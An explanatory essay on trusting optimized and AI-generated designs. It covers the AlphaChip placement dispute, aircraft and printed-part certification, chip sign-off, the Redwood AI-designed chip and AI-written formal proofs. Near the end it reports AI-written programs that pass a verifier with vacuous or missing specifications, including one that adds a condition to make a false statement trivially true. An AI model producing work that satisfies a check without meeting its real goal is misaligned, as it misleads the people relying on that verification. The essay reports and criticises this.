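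The main new idea was to reuse what the program learned on one block when placing the next. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained part of the network to predict the reward for 10,000 existing layouts, so that it would learn which features of a netlist matter. They then trained the whole program on 20 blocks for 48 hours. This pre-trained version can place a new block in under a second, or train further on that block for a few hours to improve the result. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained version reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than a version trained from scratch.

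Nobody can say why a particular macro is in a particular square, and sometimes there may be no reason. Ariane's 133 macros are all the same size, and Markov reports that when researchers shuffled them, the chip's measurements barely changed.

### The results on five blocks

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, a chip for running AI programs. They compared it with layouts by human engineers and by RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that push one another apart. The figures for the engineers and AlphaChip were:

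| Block | Wire length (m), engineers / AlphaChip | Worst timing violation (ps), engineers / AlphaChip | Total timing violation (ns), engineers / AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1 / 51.3 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 |
| 2 | 62.9 / 59.1 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 |
| 3 | 20.7 / 20.8 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 |
| 4 | 29.2 / 28.5 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 |
| 5 | 38.0 / 36.6 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141 |

AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller than the human designers' on every block, but its total violations were larger on three. Its wires were shorter than theirs on three blocks and about the same length on the other two. RePlAce produced the shortest wires on blocks 3, 4 and 5, but its worst violation was larger than AlphaChip's on every block. The paper's summary, "superior or comparable" to humans in all key metrics, slightly overstates AlphaChip's results on total timing violations.

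The paper also claimed that its method did in six hours what took experts months. Markov objects that the six hours exclude 48 hours of pre-training. This matters less if Google reuses the pre-trained version, since 48 hours spread over 25 blocks adds about two hours to each. It is harder to answer his other objection, that the paper did not say who the human designers were or how long they had spent on each block.

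### Use in Google's own chips

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e (2020), 15 in its v5p (2021), 25 in its Trillium (2022) and 7 in its Axion processor (2024). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that in all three TPU generations, AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on average than the TPU design team's. It adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

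Every chip has to pass the same sign-off checks, however its macros were placed, so these layouts must have been good enough to manufacture. It is less clear whether they were better than what other methods would have produced. Markov speculates that Google may have been "dogfooding" (using its own product for its own sake) on blocks where quality mattered little. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They point out that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and say it took them a long time to get the TPU team to trust their layouts. The rising number of layouts supports their account, but Google has not published measurements for the individual blocks.

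Goldie and colleagues also describe an internal test from May 2020 that compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This test is probably the best evidence for AlphaChip, because it used final measurements on blocks Google cared about. But vendors' licenses generally forbid publishing such comparisons, so nobody outside Google can check the results.

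### Chatterjee's study and lawsuit

Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, raised the first objections in October 2020, before the *Nature* paper appeared. He and several colleagues, including Markov, argued in a study called *Stronger Baselines* that Google had compared its method with a weak version of simulated annealing.

Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s. The program starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some that make the score worse, but less and less often as the run goes on. The resulting layout has no more of a design rationale than AlphaChip's.

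Google's version could swap, shift and mirror macros. The *Stronger Baselines* team added two more kinds of change and a better way to choose the starting layout. According to Markov, the improved version usually beat AlphaChip's score in less time. The tests covered 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM designs. The team had access to Google's code and also tried pre-training, which made little difference.

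Google refused to let them publish. Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee within the company found that the experiments did not support the study's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts, and that AlphaChip, run with these scripts, scored much better than in the study and beat the improved annealing. Each side therefore says it won on Google's own blocks, and outsiders cannot access the blocks or the full code.

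Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. Chatterjee sued for wrongful termination, claiming to have been fired for threatening to tell Google's chief executive and board about suspected fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. In August 2023 a California judge allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, which covers events into 2026, gives no later outcome.

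### The San Diego replication of 2023

In January 2022, Google released code for the method under the name Circuit Training. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, set out to test it. Kahng was well placed to do so because he had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written the journal's friendly commentary on it. He wrote that the results "can indeed seem magical" to people who had long worked on chip design, as quoted in *Communications of the ACM* (2023). He had also helped create RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed AlphaChip could beat.

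Google released two important parts of its method, the reward calculation and the standard-cell placement, only as compiled programs without source code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues worked out what these programs did and wrote their own versions. They concluded in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that human experts and simulated annealing produced better layouts than Google's method in most of the cases they tried.

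Goldie and colleagues say that this did not test their method. The San Diego group did no pre-training, which they compare to judging the Go-playing program AlphaGo by a version that had never been trained on a game of Go. The group used 26 processes to generate practice layouts, against 512 in the original work, and half as many graphics processors. On at least four designs, it stopped training while the program was still improving. Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technology, while Google's used 7 nanometers or less, where wiring becomes congested sooner.

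The San Diego group replied that it could not repeat Google's pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 blocks nor the code for it. Google's instructions also said that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues counter that pre-training just means running the program on several designs first, which the code had always allowed. The group could have done that, though only with designs very different from Google's. Google's objection to the lack of pre-training was fair, but it had given outsiders good reason to think the step was optional.

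### Investigations and retractions

On September 20, 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that its editors were investigating the performance claims. A day later it published the retraction of Kahng's commentary. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also mentions the retraction. According to Wikipedia, the commentary was retracted because new information about Google's methods had changed Kahng's assessment.

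*Nature* finished its review in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, one of its senior editors wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the original authors. At the same time, Google announced the name AlphaChip and released the weights of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, so outsiders could finally test the method with pre-training.

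The addendum also dealt with a step that the 2021 paper had left out. Google's software had used rough positions from a commercial program to group the standard cells into clusters. Critics suspected that AlphaChip owed some of its success to those positions, and the San Diego group's 2023 tests suggested that using them shortened the wires by up to 10 percent. Google then tested one TPU block with and without the positions and found a difference of less than 1 percent. When the San Diego group repeated its own test on a different design with newer code, it also found no benefit. The omitted step therefore probably did not matter much.

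In November 2024, *Communications of the ACM* published Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Markov reviewed the two earlier studies and listed weaknesses in the method itself. AlphaChip confines macros to a coarse grid and places them one by one, and it cannot go back and move them as simulated annealing can. On one of the IBM designs, the grid spread small macros apart, and the wires were 60 percent longer than RePlAce's. Markov also noted that the 2021 paper claimed better timing although the reward did not include timing.

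The article also said that allegations of fraud "still stand". Goldie and colleagues replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the article gave no evidence for this claim. They also accused Markov of hiding two conflicts of interest: he had co-authored *Stronger Baselines* and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Markov's preprint had disclosed both by April 2024, so the complaint could apply only to the published article.

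Wikipedia reports that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the magazine, has since added an expression of concern to the article, saying that it is investigating "the content and transparency of disclosure". A September 2025 copy of the article doesn't have the notice, so the ACM seems to have added it later. The notice concerns disclosure, so the technical arguments still have to be judged by the experiments.

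### The fully routed comparison

The San Diego group then repeated its work to address most of the objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) used Google's pre-trained network, 256 processes to generate layouts instead of 26, and twice as many training rounds as Google suggested. They kept to eight graphics processors because a later paper by Google's researchers had recommended that setup. They also improved their simulated annealing, which ran 80 searches in parallel and, at nine points during the run, replaced them all with copies of the best eight.

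The group tested three public designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. It had commercial software route every layout completely and measured the wires that resulted, in meters:

| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
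| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

Cadence sells chip-design software, including a macro placer. For the third technology, at 12 nanometers, the group published only ratios, to protect the manufacturer's secrets. The Cadence layouts needed 14 to 34 percent less wire than AlphaChip's at 12 nanometers.

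AlphaChip beat the human layouts of Ariane in two technologies, and it had smaller total timing violations than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases. But simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, and Cadence's placer did so in all nine.

The methods differed more in running time and cost. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometers, AlphaChip took 64 hours, simulated annealing 11 hours and Cadence's placer 20 minutes. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, that comes to about $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for simulated annealing. They estimate that AlphaChip would run about 2.6 times as fast on the equipment Google suggests, which would cut its time to about 25 hours, still more than twice that of simulated annealing.

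Pre-training helped less than Google's researchers had said. On Ariane, a version that started from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones. Pre-training mattered more on a larger design with 532 macros, which the group made by joining four copies of Google's own 7-nanometer Ariane. Training from scratch failed on this design, but training succeeded when it started from a pre-trained model. Simulated annealing still produced a layout with 12 percent less estimated wire, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

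The comparison has some weaknesses. The group prepared each netlist with Cadence's macro positions and used Cadence's software to finish and measure every layout, which may have given Cadence's placer an advantage. That advantage would not explain why simulated annealing and human designers also did well. The group also left out DREAMPlace, a newer method of placing standard cells that Google now recommends, because it wanted to test the 2021 claims. Google had trained its network on TPU blocks, which may be poor preparation for other designs.

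### Why a better score did not mean a better chip

The study's results also show a flaw in AlphaChip's reward, since a layout could score better on it and still produce a worse finished block. On MemPool Group at 7 nanometers, AlphaChip's layout scored 1.06 on the reward's combined measure of wire length, congestion and density, where lower is better, and Cadence's scored 1.54. After routing, however, Cadence's layout had 15 percent less wire and about a third of AlphaChip's total timing violation.

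To test this more generally, Cheng and colleagues routed 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with good scores, and ranked them by score and by each final measurement. For wire length the rank correlation was 0.40, which means that in a random pair of these layouts, the one with the better score would have shorter wires about 70 percent of the time. For timing the correlation was below 0.1, so choosing by score was hardly better than choosing at random.

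Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this test for using only layouts with good scores, and the same objection applies here, because a proxy may reliably separate bad layouts from decent ones even if it cannot rank the best. They also point out that useful proxies are often only weakly correlated with the real goal. But by the end of a search most of the remaining candidates are good, and if the proxy cannot rank them, the program may spend hours improving the proxy score without improving the layout.

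The timing of the finished chip also varied by chance. In nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch on the same design, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, while the total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. This casts some doubt on the 2021 timing figures, which came from only five blocks, because a twofold difference on one block could easily be luck.

### Results on public designs

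Chip researchers normally compare placement programs on shared test designs, known as benchmarks, so that a company can show how well its software works without revealing its own chips. The 2021 paper gave no final measurements for any public design. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has tracked such results for more than 20 years, told *Communications of the ACM* in "Updates Spark Uproar" that if AlphaChip worked as claimed, Google could easily fix this by running the benchmarks itself, "and we would all be astonished at how good it is".

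Madden's chart shows average wire length over 18 designs relative to RePlAce, which scores 1. Simulated annealing scores 1.17 and Google's method scores 1.35, meaning it used 35 percent more wire than RePlAce. The Google figure comes from the San Diego group's first replication, which did not include pre-training.

Wikipedia's claim that Google has never offered comparisons on common benchmarks is not quite right. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), which Goldie and Mirhoseini co-wrote, compared an improved version of the method with academic programs on public designs. Markov replies that each of these designs has only a handful of macros, and that the paper showed an improvement in the proxy score but not in the finished chips. Both points are reasonable, and the comparison did not end the argument.

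The organizers of an open macro placement contest in 2023 judged entries on 198 designs that the contestants had not seen. According to Markov, the top six teams all used conventional optimization without machine learning. Google did not enter, and the contest's penalty for slow programs would have counted against AlphaChip.

### Learned placement in 2026

*Nature* has not retracted the paper, which now carries an addendum. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the paper's claims, and Wikipedia lists none since. Wikipedia also reports that the paper's lead researchers have moved to a company called Ricursive.

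Companies that sell chip-design software have not rushed to copy the method. Wikipedia quotes Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, as saying in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of chip design had not "really panned out". Andersen is not a neutral judge, because Synopsys is a competitor, but the company would also have a strong incentive to adopt a method that worked.

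University researchers have continued to develop the idea, and several have changed the parts that critics objected to. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that good placement depends on much that the usual proxies leave out, such as power supply and the empty margins around macros. It proposes learning the reward from layouts by human experts. The learned reward might capture knowledge that engineers have never written into a formula, but it would also replace three readable terms with another trained model, making it harder to say what the program was optimizing for.

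*Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. It also describes MaskRegulate, a 2024 program that starts from an existing layout and rewards regular arrangements of macros as well as the usual qualities. Regular arrangements are meant to improve the finished chip, but they may also be easier for an engineer to follow.

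Learning may work better as an addition to older methods than as a replacement. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, a Stanford student project, Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg trained a program to improve RePlAce's layouts. The results beat RePlAce on 16 of 17 public designs, and the students believed no earlier learned placer had done better than RePlAce overall on that set. However, they measured success by the proxy score, so the layouts may not make better chips.

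Many other learned placers have the same gap in their evidence. Cheng and colleagues complain that papers since 2021 have mostly reported results on old contest designs, without routing the layouts or measuring power and timing.

### A comparison that needed no explanation

An engineer can find out which of two layouts of the same block is better by routing both and comparing their wires, power and timing. That should have made AlphaChip's superiority much easier to establish than, say, the cause of an odd effect in Thompson's circuit.

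Outsiders had difficulty checking the comparisons that favored AlphaChip because those comparisons used blocks that only Google has, undocumented work by human designers, and commercial programs that Google could not name. Outsiders had to use other designs, and AlphaChip mostly lost on those. Both sets of results could be correct, because a program trained on many TPU blocks may be very good at laying them out but mediocre with other designs.

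Engineers cannot predict whether any advantage AlphaChip has on TPU blocks would carry over to another processor, because nobody can say what produces it. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing a few blocks from an old TPU and the layouts it used for them, so others could try to improve on those layouts.

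## How such designs are approved for use

Google could put AlphaChip's layouts into production without anyone having to explain them, because they passed the same checks as any other layout. Most approval rules for aircraft, spacecraft and chips similarly require evidence that a product will behave as specified, but they seldom require a reason for its form.

Section 25.601 of the US rules for large airplanes, *14 CFR Part 25*, forbids features that experience has shown to be hazardous or unreliable and requires tests of any questionable design detail. An engineer can therefore put a bone-like bracket on an airliner without knowing why each strut is there, but must provide substantial evidence of how the bracket behaves.

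### Approving an aircraft part

The engineer needs to know how strong the metal is. Section 25.613, reproduced in the eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires enough tests of the material to support a statistical claim about its strength. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rule. The agency's *AC 25.613-1* (2003) distinguishes a metal's strength properties from its design values, which engineers may use to show that a part is strong enough. The FAA developed the current version of the rule with European authorities, according to its *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003).

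The design value depends on what would happen if a member broke. If a single member carries the load, and losing it would destroy the component's structural integrity, engineers need 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the material is stronger than the design value. If other members could safely take over the load, engineers need the same confidence for only 90 percent of the material.

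Engineers can meet the requirement by testing n specimens and using the strength of the weakest as the design value. The chance that all n come from the strongest 99 percent of the material is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 specimens. For the strongest 90 percent, it takes only 29. Engineers can test fewer if the strengths follow a bell curve. For example, 30 specimens with an average strength of 450 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10 support a design value of about 419 for a single member and 432 for a redundant one.

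The engineer has to know whether the load has another path through the part if a strut fails. For an optimized bracket with 12 struts, a program can delete each strut in turn and simulate the rest, which takes 12 runs. Testing every pair of struts takes 66. But a bracket made in one piece may be less redundant than these runs suggest, because a crack can spread through a joint from one strut to the next. In a riveted structure, a crack often stops at the edge of a piece.

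The part must also take the limit load, the greatest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending, and then hold 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds. Engineers may rely on calculation alone only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown it to be reliable. Otherwise they have to run tests.

Section 25.571 deals with damage. Engineers must show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the airplane's operational life. They apply the loads of many flights to test structures, and they calculate how a crack would grow. In many aluminum alloys, a crack of length *a* under a fixed pattern of loads grows by roughly c × a^1.5 per flight, where c depends on the alloy and the stress. The number of flights between the length inspectors can detect and the length at which the part would break is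 then

N = (2/c) × (1/√a_detectable − 1/√a_critical)

If the critical length is 10 millimeters, inspectors who can find a crack when it is 1 millimeter long have 3.7 times as many flights to catch it as inspectors who can't find it until it reaches 4 millimeters. Engineers usually schedule inspections to give inspectors at least two chances to find the crack.

Inspectors also have to be able to reach the part. An earlier rule for small airplanes (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) required designers to provide a way to service every part that needed maintenance or inspection. The rules for large airplanes have a similar section.

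### Printed parts

A milled bracket starts as a block of metal whose strength the supplier has already tested. A 3D printer forms the metal and the shape together, usually by melting powder one thin layer at a time. The part's strength therefore depends on the powder, the machine's settings, the printing direction and how quickly each region cools.

NASA's standard for 3D-printed spaceflight parts, NASA-STD-6030, controls the whole manufacturing process. A manufacturer has to qualify a particular combination of machine, powder and settings, and document how it will produce each part. Each build includes test coupons, simple bars that engineers pull apart to check that the results match those from the qualified process. Engineers also cut up an early copy of the part, because a thin strut can cool differently from a coupon printed beside it.

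The standard classifies parts by the consequences of failure, the margin of strength, and how hard they are to print and inspect. It also requires a structural integrity rationale, a written account of why engineers trust the part to hold. This account can leave out why the part has its shape.

The FAA's guidance on printed engine parts likewise focuses on the powder, the machine and the process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) encourages companies to discuss printed parts with it early and expects more evidence for parts whose failure would be dangerous.

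### Where free-form parts cause trouble

Inspection is often the hardest step in approval. Inspectors commonly look for surface cracks with a dye that seeps into them, but they must be able to reach and clean the surface, and the rough finish of a printed part can hold dye even where there is no crack. Ultrasound works best on regular shapes, because curved struts scatter the echoes. An X-ray scanner can image the inside of a part, but thick metal absorbs the rays, and the detail gets coarser as the part gets larger. If a part 200 millimeters wide fills a detector 2,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.1 millimeters. A pore usually has to span several pixels to be recognizable, and a tightly closed crack may not show up at all.

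Inspectors have to prove that they can find flaws of a given size. One accepted method is to find all 29 of 29 test flaws, which gives 95 percent confidence that they can find at least 90 percent of flaws that size. But the test flaws should be in places like those on the real part, and an optimized part may have many different kinds.

Milling avoids much of this difficulty, since an inspector can usually see the surfaces that a straight cutter can reach. That is another reason for McClelland's advice to mill most of NASA's optimized parts.

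Engineers also know where earlier conventional brackets cracked, and can check whether their calculations would have predicted those cracks. A new free-form part may have no similar predecessor, so engineers have less reason to trust the calculations and need more tests.

Optimization tends to spread the load evenly. Instead of two or three highly stressed places, such as the edges of bolt holes, a part may have dozens that are nearly as stressed as the worst. If each place independently has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, a part with 50 of them has an almost 5 percent chance of a flaw in at least one. A fatigue test on a single copy could easily miss such a flaw.

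### Chip sign-off

Software carries out most of the final checks on a digital chip:

| Check | What the software compares | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Shapes in the layout with the factory's limits on widths and gaps | Every shape |
| Layout against schematic | Components and connections in the layout with the circuit diagram | Every connection |
| Logical equivalence | The finished gates with the designers' description of the logic | Every input |
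| Timing | The slowest expected delay on each path with the time allowed | Every path, except those that engineers exclude |
| Power | Voltage drops and currents in the supply wires with safe limits | Often only the activity that engineers simulate |

Equivalence-checking software mathematically proves that two versions of a circuit are logically equivalent. It connects them so that a combined output is 1 whenever their outputs differ, then proves that no input can produce a 1. Testing every input to a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers would take 2^64 trials, or nearly 600 years at a billion trials a second.

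The design-rule and schematic checks are also exhaustive, but they compare only shapes and connections, not behavior. The timing check covers every path without simulating any inputs. Its result depends on the factory's delay figures and on the engineers' list of exceptions, such as paths that no signal ever uses. A wrong entry in the list can hide a real fault. Part of the power check simulates the chip's activity, so it can miss a rare burst that overloads a wire.

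None of these checks establishes that the designers' description was itself correct. Engineers test that mostly by simulation, and they use coverage to measure how much of the design the tests reached. But Vedantam (2026) points out in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* that coverage does not show that the result was correct. An AI agent raised the coverage of one small design from 67 to 100 percent, but this did not show whether the data came through intact.

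More testing of the same kind may not help much. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted 124 security faults in 31 small hardware designs. An automatic test generator that did not use AI caught 36 of them with tests 32 steps long and 75 with 64 steps. With 128 steps, it caught only three more.

### Why analog and radio chips have weaker checks

An analog circuit's output is a voltage or wave that can take any value, and it depends on noise, temperature and small differences between transistors. Engineers usually have no exact logical description to compare it with. They simulate the circuit at selected temperatures and supply voltages, then add random manufacturing variations. If 1,000 random versions all pass, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of chips will fail.

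A pixelated radio layout weakens the schematic check further. Since the pattern contains no standard components that the software can recognize, the schematic typically represents it as a box with certain scattering parameters. The software can confirm that the right wires enter the box, but not that the pattern inside works as a filter. Evidence of filtering comes from an electromagnetic simulation and, eventually, from measurements of the finished chip.

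Chips for aircraft must meet a standard that comes closer to requiring an explanation. Under DO-254, which the FAA and EASA both recognize, engineers trace requirements through the design and into the tests. For the most critical functions, they also have to identify which parts of the hardware carry out each function and what happens if those parts fail. Thompson's circuit would have great difficulty meeting this standard even if it passed every test, because disconnected cells affected its output.

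### Redwood and the problem of independence

A test is stronger evidence when the person who writes it did not write the design. If one engineer misreads a requirement and writes both, the design and the test will contain the same mistake, so the test will not catch it. Having different people write them reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different students had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

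In August 2026 a California startup, Architect Labs, announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. According to the abstract of the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system then produced the logic, verification environment, formal proofs and firmware in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification.

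The company reports checks with commercial chip-design tools, its own formal engine, and tests on real hardware. The commercial tools are the most independent check because other companies wrote them. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) concludes that simulators, formal engines and solvers remain essential for establishing correctness, even when a language model organizes the work. But a simulator runs only the tests it is given. Redwood reached 95 percent coverage in every block in a test environment that the same AI system had written.

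The hardware was an AMD Versal FPGA running at 250 MHz. According to the company's announcement, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), no defects appeared when the first version of the logic moved from simulation to the FPGA. Redwood then ran language models such as Qwen. This is useful evidence because Architect Labs did not create those models and anyone can check what they produce on other hardware. However, it tests the design only in situations that arise when those models run.

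The FPGA cannot test the parts of a chip that do not exist yet. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the comparison in the headline rests on a projection. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, gives the figures:

| | Clock | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood on the FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 |
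| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 |
| Redwood as an 8-nanometer chip, projected | not given | 49 |

A token is a word or piece of a word. The projected speed is about four times the measured one, roughly what the FPGA design would achieve if it ran at the Jetson's clock speed. Redwood has not yet gone through physical design, tests on silicon, or the layout, timing and power checks for a manufactured chip. The Redwood paper reports that only 14 percent of chip projects succeed with their first silicon.

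Architect seems to value human checking. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff Design Verification* sought engineers with 10 to 15 years of experience to help verify AI-generated designs. Keeping some checks out of the AI's reach also adds independence. Vedantam did this with a separate program that compared the data entering and leaving a memory buffer, and the program found a bug in test code that Vedantam had written by hand.

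### Proof in place of explanation

Digital designs can be proved correct, which gives stronger assurance than testing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter how the AI found it or whether anyone can follow it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so they need other kinds of assurance.

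In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

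People could not review these proofs by reading them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long. The proof establishes that the program will not crash, but a person learns little from it about how the program works.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof also leaves the risk that the mathematical model differs from the real program, and the risk that the specification differs from what people wanted. Anthropic reduced the first risk by working on compiled code, so that a compiler error could not make the program differ from the code covered by the proof. But its proofs still assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a processor and operating system that behave as the model describes.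 Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for the more common x86 processors.

The second risk is harder to reduce. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy a rule against crashing. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a program had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal mathematics. The correct value is 45. The program added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement became true only because it never applies, and a proof checker would accept it.

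Formal verification can often leave a program's output unchecked. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another group's published method to have Claude write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one set of problems. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs didn't state what the output should be, so the verifier had confirmed only that they were well formed, finished running and met similar basic conditions. Because the method never asked for such a statement, Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results. Their own system accepted only programs that referred to a specification, but 11 to 15 percent of those still failed hidden tests.

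People therefore still have to understand the specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct found that the main human bottleneck was preparing the definitions and theorem statements, which auditors had to read line by line. This is much less work than understanding the whole design. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who used AI agents to build a system, from application software down to a chip design, in five weeks. That person states exactly how strongly each layer was verified.

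Engineers have nothing quite like this for a bracket or an antenna. They can prove things about the equations that describe a bracket. If those equations are linear, for instance, simulating one load along each of three axes determines the response to a force in any direction at the same point. But the equations don't account for pores in the metal, and no proof can rule them out.

### Is testing enough?

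Tests are a strong basis for approval when they can cover everything that matters. This was true of NASA's evolved antenna, and explaining each bend would have added little. Regulators have already approved drugs on the evidence of trials before anyone knew how the drugs worked. Explanations can also be wrong. Thompson first suspected that his circuit compared delayed copies of its signal, and engineers who based their tests on that idea would have looked for the wrong faults.

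A test covers only the conditions that someone thought of. For example, JPL's evolved NAND gate passed fast tests but failed a slow one. An engineer who knows that stored charge leaks away has a reason to run the slow test.

Even a test of the right condition can mislead people who do not understand what affects the result. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight, after about 1,290 and 900 flights, and investigators blamed metal fatigue in the pressurized cabin. The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure before it failed, but it had earlier pressurized the same section to about twice the normal level. This stretched the metal at its most highly stressed points and left it in compression, which slowed the growth of cracks. The designers could have explained what each part of the cabin was for, but they did not realize that the earlier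 test had made the section unusually durable.

To approve a design, engineers most need to know how it could fail, even if they can't explain every feature. For an optimized bracket, they can learn much of this from knowledge of metals and a simulation of each load. But the timing effect in Thompson's circuit is still unidentified, so to approve the circuit, an engineer would need to test it on old chips to find out how it ages.

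## How optimized designs fail

Engineers can predict some of the ways an optimized design may fail without understanding the design, because the causes lie in how searches work. A search favors candidates whose scores overstate their performance, whether through luck or a flaw in the simulator. It also removes strength that the objective function doesn't reward, and it optimizes a design only for the conditions someone specified.

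### The luckiest candidate

Suppose a search produces 100 amplifiers, all with a true efficiency of 30 percent, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest reading will average about 35 percent, although the amplifier that produced it is no better than the others.

If the measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner of 3 equally good candidates scores too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. The excess rises to 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000. Each measurement is correct on average, and the bias comes only from choosing the highest. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Their 2007 correction changed some of the paper's figures but kept the finding that the excess shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. The winner is then more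 likely to be the best candidate. The excess is also smaller when similar designs share the same error.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winning design again and ignore the first score. This requires one more evaluation, which is quick on a test bench but may take months if it means manufacturing another chip. If engineers retest the top ten designs and keep the best of the new scores, that score will also tend to be too high, though by less.

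Smith and Winkler instead propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each score toward the average. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, it is

adjusted score = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

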